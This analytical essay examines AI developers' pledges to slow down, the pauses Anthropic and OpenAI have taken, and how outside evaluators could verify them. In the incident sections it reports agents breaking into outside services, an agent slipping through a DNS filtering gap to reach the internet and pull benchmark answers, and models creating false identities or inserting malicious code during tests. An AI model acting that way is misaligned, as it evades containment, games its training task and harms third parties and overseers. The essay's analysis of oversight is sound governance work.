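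Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the new version effectively preserves the aims of the old one. But the exception for close competition could cover almost every case, given how small Amodei thinks the gaps between American developers are. The company also writes the safety arguments and decides whether they are good enough, so it could approve any model it wanted to release. Still, Anthropic might not have kept the old pledge if a careless rival had been about to overtake it, in which case the revision changed what the company said more than what it would have done.

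Anthropic replaced its unilateral pledge with a proposal for a collective one, the internationally verified pause that Fudan University summarised. Tech Trenches called the proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

In November, Amodei made a different promise, writing that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as WPXI reported. Under this promise, stopping depends on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, not on what rivals do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds this belief or how he would discover that it was wrong.

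### OpenAI's pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The promise would have moved resources from capability to safety, though it did not directly slow development. Less than a year later, the team's leader, Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, according to Digidai's *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Longterm Wiki concludes that the 20% "never fully materialized".

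Leike was in a position to know how much computing power his team received, though he had just left in a dispute. Outsiders cannot tell without figures from OpenAI. The pledge was also less generous than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of a fixed 2023 stock. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, that fifth would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later.

OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

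OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's exception. It applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic need only lack a significant lead. OpenAI must also acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders would know when it had used the clause. But OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met, and if several developers adopted the clause, one reckless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards.

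OpenAI made a broader promise in a September 2026 post on automating research. It said it would respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment, whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. It cited its August pause as an example. OpenAI did not define an unacceptable risk, but it paused training again two weeks later.

### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually signed on to the 2023 commitments to the White House, each making the same eight promises. These covered testing, information sharing, the protection of model weights, labels for AI-generated content and similar measures, but none required a company to slow down.

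Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and graded each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The method gives credit only for public evidence, and a company might reasonably keep some security measures secret, so one that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The scores are therefore a lower bound on how far companies kept their promises. Even so, a company could have said that it had an outside security review without revealing anything useful to a thief.

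### Ten slowdowns compared

Companies have also held back models and stopped training. In each of the ten cases below, the developer chose when to start the slowdown and still decides when to end it, so the table does not list who controls the timing.

| What the developer held back | Reason | Length | Cost | Evidence beyond the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, Anthropic, 2022 | Precaution | About six months | Lost business, no figure | Date of the eventual release |
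| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic, 2025 | Warning from safety staff | Almost a week of tests | Short delay | Press account |
| Open-weight model, OpenAI, 2025 | More safety tests | Less than four weeks after the second delay | Short delay | Publicly announced release plan |
| Mythos, Anthropic, 2026 | Judged too dangerous for the public | February to June | Part of a several-month lead, by Anthropic's estimate | Announcement in April, before release |
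| RL training, OpenAI, summer 2026 | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost", no figure | Outside report on the incident, but not on the pause |
| Riskier RL environments, Anthropic, summer 2026 | Break-ins by agents | Several weeks | No figure | Government tests found similar behaviour |
| Training of top models, OpenAI, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | 11 days | One model's training abandoned | Public software fix from the security tests |
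| Next model's pretraining, Anthropic, from November 2026 | Precaution | At least six weeks | Lost ground, no figure | Earlier disclosure to investors |
| General release of new frontier models, Anthropic, 2026 | Weak detection of misuse | Open-ended | "Costly delays", no figure | Customers can see whether new models appear |
| Use of new models in capability research, Anthropic, 2026 | Precaution | 14 days per model | No figure | None |

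### Finished models held back

Anthropic first slowed down before it had published any policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, with "real commercial consequences". ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023. Outsiders can check those dates but not when Claude became good enough to sell. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first widely popular chatbot, and the delay may have been the most expensive slowdown on the list.

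The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was a small test of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful, according to Infobae, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

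This is the clearest example of a published policy leading to a delay. Anthropic had written down the danger it was looking for, staff raised the alarm, and commercial pressure did not stop the tests. But the tests gave reassuring results within days, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would have waited months if they had gone badly.

That summer, OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight model in several years. Anyone can download and run such a model, so a developer cannot withdraw it later. Altman announced the first delay in June after an unexpected research result and did not cite safety. In July he postponed the model again, indefinitely, for more safety tests. Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν* reported that the company had planned to release it the following week. OpenAI released the model in early August. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had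 released its own open model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the second delay, so customers who wanted an open model did not have to wait for OpenAI. Kimi K2 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several tests of coding agents.

The four-month hold on Mythos was longer and probably more costly. Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public in April 2026, which is evidence that it existed well before its June release. An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, so withholding a product does not always keep the model away from outsiders. Anthropic kept selling its Opus models throughout, so it gave up income from its strongest model but stayed in the market.

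Anthropic began withholding Mythos in February, the same month it removed its pledge to pause. That spring, the company showed more restraint than the policy change alone would have led people to expect.

### OpenAI's pause after Hugging Face

OpenAI slowed down in stages after its agents broke into Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, four unnamed services. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the stopped work piece by piece. It also paused RL training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run only on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

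The incident was one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other was a published threshold, since OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. But OpenAI found its Preparedness Framework insufficient and said it needed a broader approach covering every stage of training.

Independent evidence supports OpenAI's account of why it paused. METR and Redwood staff examined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The actions included attempts to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings gave OpenAI a good reason to stop,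 but they do not confirm which training runs it stopped or for how long.

OpenAI's largest run was on hold in mid-August, but much of the company's research continued. The number of experiments per researcher was then at its highest level since January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported on September 8.

The pause may still have had an effect despite that record. The figure is a count of experiments, not of the computing power they use, so many small tests could raise it while the most important training was paused. Researchers might even have run more small experiments because they could not run large ones. But the record shows that they still had plenty to do during the pause, and some of what they learned could make later models more capable.

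The new monitoring was the clearest lasting cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not charge customers for the extra computing power. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this one recurs and grows with the amount of work OpenAI monitors. OpenAI would also find it harder to divert this computing power to other projects than the computing power it pledged in 2023, as long as it refuses to run the work without monitoring.

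### Eleven days in September

On September 20, a little over three weeks after the largest run resumed, another OpenAI agent reached the internet. Its training task was to identify a person from clues in a public blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried outside search engines, but those requests failed. It then guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent also found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to consult a public chatbot.

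OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. The safety case depended on the agent being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, but the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after that, partly because an expected automatic shutdown did not happen.

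In August, OpenAI had set two targets for its new monitoring. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if, after another 30 minutes, they still could not tell whether an alert about a serious breach was false. The September alert met the first target. If the second applied to this incident, staff missed it by about two hours. The August slowdown had therefore improved detection without making containment dependable.

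This time, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further attacks on its own defences before restarting. It also said it would not resume training the model involved, although the training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning that training was a real loss, but OpenAI did not say how much the training had cost.

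OpenAI announced the restart on October 23. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement that RL training and internal use of frontier models had resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That dates the start of the pause to September 20, the day of the incident. But OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later, so most of its training may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI also resumed training about three weeks before it told the public.

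There is better outside evidence for OpenAI's security work than for the pause itself. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environment, and gave them code and hints. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Their discoveries included a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's maintainers had since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Outsiders can therefore confirm at least one result of the security work, but this does not show whether training had stopped, because OpenAI could have tested its defences while its models trained.

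OpenAI judged the repaired system's protections sufficient for a restart but accepted that later models might find other gaps.

### Anthropic from August to January

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause.

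Anthropic may already have begun a pause of several weeks when it said it had no need to slow down. The pause and the statement are compatible if the company meant that its overall pace was acceptable, but outsiders who relied on the statement would have had the wrong impression of what was happening in its training.

Stopping cyber evaluations also has a safety drawback. Some of these tests had let agents break into real organisations, so Anthropic had good reason to stop testing until it could contain the agents. But companies use evaluations to learn what their models can do, so a long halt would leave Anthropic knowing less about the models it was still building.

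Anthropic announced three precautions in November: the pretraining delay, the hold on general release of new frontier models and the fourteen-day wait. The company had already mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus.

Anthropic will hold back general release until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. This condition is more specific than being satisfied with progress, but the company has not published a target detection rate. The delays that Amodei called costly also affected launches inside the company, Scripps News reported.

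Anthropic kept releasing other models throughout this period. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), one day after the company disclosed its RL pause. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, three weeks before Amodei announced the hold on new frontier models. Anthropic decides which releases count as new frontier models rather than updates, so the hold could cover few releases or many.

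Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the fourteen-day wait or publishing a log of the jobs that used a new model. But unlike the other two measures, the wait has a fixed length, so employees at least have a definite rule to judge the company by.

### What rivals did during the pauses

When one company slowed down, its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before the pause ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, in the month Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining.

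These release dates are evidence only that rivals did not hold back their products in response to OpenAI's pause. They do not show that anyone exploited it, because developers plan releases long in advance, and a model that came out in late September had finished most of its training before OpenAI stopped. Any decision to speed up training would take months to affect releases.

Google did not visibly join the slowdown. Freedom Bunker reported Google's claim that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google did withhold Argon in a limited way, by restricting access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

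In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Meta had released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, eight days before OpenAI described its pause, and the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presents the two companies as opposites.

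Zuckerberg's position is coherent, because a company can delay a product with a known fault without believing that every developer should train more slowly. His position would mean that Meta does not regard its delay as a first step towards collective restraint. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, made the opposite case to Axios in August, arguing that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

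### Stopping after an incident and stopping in advance

Three of the slowdowns followed incidents in training or testing. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work that could repeat the failure, repaired some of their defences and resumed within weeks. The motive is easier to believe in these cases because outsiders have independent evidence of at least some of the incidents. But a company that resumes once it has fixed one fault may not have looked for others. OpenAI's September incident supports this concern because it came so soon after the August repairs, although the later tests did search for new routes of escape.

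Precautionary slowdowns can prevent a first failure as well as a repeat. They have also tended to last longer. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months and Mythos for about four, and its pretraining delay is at least six weeks. Most of that time delayed releases rather than training. The weakness of these cases is that no public event explains why the company stopped.

Responses to incidents and precautions overlap somewhat. OpenAI's August pause was both a response to an attack and a precaution about Astra, and Anthropic's November measures followed a summer of break-ins, though Amodei did not tie them to any particular one. A developer may need an incident to convince its own staff that precautions are worth the delay.

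### Pledges compared with acts

Written pledges have been poor predictors of what companies did. OpenAI apparently never fully provided the computing power it promised in 2023, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without ever having paused for long under it. Anthropic then held back Mythos and postponed pretraining, though no published rule required either. thezvi similarly writes that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

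One explanation is that companies slow down when a delay would do them little competitive harm. A company that promises a slowdown years ahead might have to carry it out just as a rival is about to take the lead, whereas a company that decides at the time can choose a delay it expects to survive. Nearly all the slowdowns in the table fit this explanation. OpenAI's two timed pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its progress had stopped for that long, a four-month doubling time implies that the time horizon of its agents on a later date would have been about 13% shorter. The pauses were partial, so the true effect was probably smaller.

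The same explanation fits Anthropic's revised policy, under which the company would pause only when it has a significant lead. If the explanation is correct, the record contains no real test of the hardest case, in which a company stops training for months while it believes that a less careful rival is overtaking it. No company on the list is known to have done this.

Pledges still had some value. The two slowdowns with the clearest link to a published policy, those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Astra, both involved a named danger and a threshold that staff could test. The 20% pledge and the promise to stop if risks become unacceptable had neither. A specific threshold gives employees a reason to raise an alarm and makes it harder for executives to ignore them. The company can still change the policy, but doing so during an alarm would be more embarrassing than doing so when there is none.

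Slowdowns also have to be judged against how fast the companies were moving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. At the central estimate, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did at its former pace. Anthropic's delay could slow it relative to its own plans and still leave it developing AI much faster than when it first promised to pause.

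## How slowdowns have been checked so far

Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026, mainly to judge how safe the companies' models were. Judging a model's safety doesn't establish whether its developer slowed down, because a developer can produce a safe model without pausing or a dangerous one after pausing for months. To confirm a slowdown, an outsider has to learn when the company had planned to act, when it acted, and what it did in the meantime. The companies presented outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

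### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was withheld. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

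News reports differ on what METR can see. CNA wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, said Anthropic could redact them. This matters because an evaluator that has read a document but cannot publish it can still say whether the company's account is true. Privileged information may matter most for checking a slowdown, since lawyers probably helped word what Anthropic told investors about its delay.

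METR's right to report on Anthropic's practices could cover a slowdown, because those practices include deciding when to start a training run and keeping a new model out of capability research for 14 days. But the reported terms don't require METR to check either.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was too small and the questions were too coarse. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, though METR approved the final text.

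METR has also come close to measuring a slowdown directly. In November, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic (August 12 to October 29), it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also too rough to reveal a short delay, because losing six weeks would change it by much less than its margin of error. Dated plans and training records would be much better evidence of a delay.

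### Other evaluators and Accenture's payment

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so Anthropic could stop one from reporting that a pause had never happened. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

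Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture raises a different problem because the two companies also do other business together. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the model evaluations and adversarial testing, and Anthropic pays for this work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

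A paid check can still be useful, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. But American law bars auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, because fear of losing that business could make them more lenient. Accenture has this conflict of interest. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, so it would not have lost a fee by reporting a critical finding, though it could still lose access.

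### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16). All four have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Findings, with redactions |
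| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that models do not do this under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, data and RL results, and can query versions of models saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has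 agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but its rule on interviews is stricter. According to the blogger Zvi, Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, Apollo could not publish an employee's claim that a training pause had been a sham without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence. It could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

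### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases.

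OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, because METR also works inside Anthropic and could accidentally reveal one company's methods to the other. Anthropic faces the same risk, though, and gave METR broader access. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet fulfilled Altman's promise, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to a colleague.

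For checking a slowdown, the topics assessors examine matter more than the access they get. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as evaluations that test claims about safety capabilities and safeguards. That definition does not clearly cover whether a training run stopped on a certain day.

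METR might still come across relevant evidence. The RL run it will study may be the one OpenAI kept on hold until August 28. If so, the dates on the run's saved versions could show when work restarted, but not whether OpenAI's other runs had stopped. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. That could help explain why OpenAI withheld a product.

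OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a promised pause had not begun, because the company could start the pause before anyone read the report.

### What Anthropic told its investors

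Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in its public prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay of November 30. It had filed a confidential draft on June 1 and filed the public version on October 26, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). In the risk section, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" postponed the start of pretraining for a new base model by "more than a month", as quoted by Tech Trenches. The filing describes a run that had not started, though NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called the delay a pause in training.

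The filing also supports Anthropic's account of its summer pauses in cyber evaluations and RL training. It describes the tests that preceded the pauses, in which an error left the test environment connected to the internet and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours.

These statements carry more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over false ones more easily. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors suing over Amodei's later essay would generally have to prove that Anthropic knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Regulators may also question a company before it sells shares, and the National Law Review explains that their staff can ask it to substantiate its business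 claims, though that does not mean they asked about the delay.

But the law deters hiding a delay more than inventing one. Investors can recover only losses that the falsehood caused. If Anthropic had invented the delay, its next model would actually be on schedule, which many investors would welcome. The company would still risk regulatory action and damage to its reputation, so it seems unlikely to have invented the delay outright. Even the sceptical Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

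The size and motive of the delay remain uncertain after the disclosure. The words "recently" and "more than a month" do not establish an original starting date. The reported account of the filing gives only one reason, protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft, which a company would also want for commercial reasons. Amodei's essay added the quality of alignment as a second reason, and both may be true.

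The prospectus also gives investors little reason to expect Anthropic to keep slowing down alone. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as committing the company to embedded evaluators but making the rest of Amodei's pacing plan depend on the whole industry. He also reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. The prospectus is therefore better evidence that one delay happened than that more will follow.

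### Employees who could contradict the company

Employees can know that a pause is false without special access, but they have to be willing to speak. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on October 1. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put the reason in writing, and that talking to METR was his job.

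OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

OpenAI suspected the fired researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The inquiry reportedly began after an article in September described an Astra design that made the model's reasoning less visible to people. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted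 messaging service. The three researchers deny breaking any rules and say in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Someone can share information for the sake of safety and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. Either way, an OpenAI employee who knew that a pause was false now has reason to think carefully before telling an evaluator. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this reluctance to speak. OpenAI's list of approved employees increases it, because the company knows in advance who is likely to talk.

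### State law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some employees who report safety concerns since January 2026. It covers staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reported that a company was still training after claiming to have paused would be protected most clearly if the pause was part of the safety framework that the law requires large developers to publish, or if the continued training was itself dangerous.

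SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that falsely claimed to have stopped training for safety reasons might break this rule, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier developer could gain from a secret training run.

A law requiring developers to admit auditors would give the auditors access, but their audits might not cover slowdowns. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its published framework would have no reason to examine the six-week delay, because no published rule required the delay. Auditors could confirm a slowdown only if the law also required them to check public statements about training dates, or required developers to put such commitments in their frameworks.

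Federal law could also remove state requirements before they had much effect. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's draft bill would have removed state rules on outside evaluation, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part of the bill.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The most obvious difference is staffing. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they receive.

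Mother Jones reports that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". But a small team is less of a handicap in checking a slowdown than in assessing a model, where even hundreds of people might miss a dangerous behaviour. Two people could probably establish when a training run began.

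Independence is a more serious difference. A bank examiner works for a public agency, and the bank cannot replace an examiner it finds difficult. Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI also chose its assessors, though it lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which may reduce one source of bias.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, also gets most of its money from fees that those banks pay. These fees threaten its independence less than Accenture's contract might threaten Accenture's, because the agency sets them and a bank cannot withhold payment over a bad report. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators to them, so that no company paid its own evaluator directly.

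The largest difference between bank examiners and embedded AI evaluators is that the examiners have legal power to compel. Federal law entitles examiners of national banks to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR can ask Anthropic for a document and complain publicly if it doesn't get it. For now, courts and government investigators have more power to obtain training records than any embedded evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state could demand internal documents in that case, and these might include training records, particularly if OpenAI cited its pauses in its defence.

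Supervisors may not use their legal powers in time. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in 2023. Bank examiners also keep most of their reports secret, while METR can publish its reports. Rivals and the public need to know that a slowdown happened. A confidential confirmation would satisfy a regulator but give competitors no reason to slow down too.

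### The original November date

An embedded evaluator could answer much of Tech Trenches' objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. METR's team was at Anthropic from August until three days after the prospectus appeared, so it was probably there when the company decided on the delay. The team could look for schedules written before that decision and ask engineers separately when they had expected to start. A company could more easily alter one planning document afterwards than every message and calendar entry that depended on it.

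An evaluator still there in January could also see whether pretraining began then, or whether a similar run had started earlier under another name. To check the fourteen-day rule, the evaluator could compare the date a model finished training with records of which research projects used the model. The evaluator would also have to judge whether a project Anthropic called safety research was really meant to make models more capable, which Amodei's essay says an evaluator could do.

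Large technical projects often start late, so the November plan might have slipped even without the decision to delay, and no record can establish exactly what would have happened. An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by checking whether the data, code and chips were ready in November. If they were, Anthropic gave up time it could have used; otherwise, some of the six-week delay would have happened anyway.

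The evaluator should also say how strong its evidence is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a framework from AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, defines four levels of assurance for AI audits. For a slowdown, a similar scale could distinguish an evaluator who read the original schedule from one who only heard about it from a manager.

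Publishing such a finding would reveal very little. METR could state that it had seen a plan, made before the decision, to start pretraining in November, and could later state that pretraining had begun in January. Anthropic has already made both months public, so it would have no obvious reason to redact either statement.

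## What evidence could prove that a slowdown happened

An evaluator who reads a company's old schedules and watches a training run begin can confirm much of what the company claims about a delay. But the company made those records, and a rival or a foreign government may want evidence that the company could not have arranged. A promise to slow down must also be specific enough to test. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Outsiders can therefore test only the specific measures Anthropic has announced.

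### Matching promises to records

| Promise | Most useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No public release | Product listings, customers' accounts | Private access for selected customers |
| Staff moved to safety work | Team records, code contributions, computing budgets | Old work under a new label |
| No large pretraining run | Chip inventories, job records, power measurements | One overlooked data centre could hold the run |
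| No use of a new model in capability research | Access logs, dates of all saved versions | Light use, and disputes about what counts |

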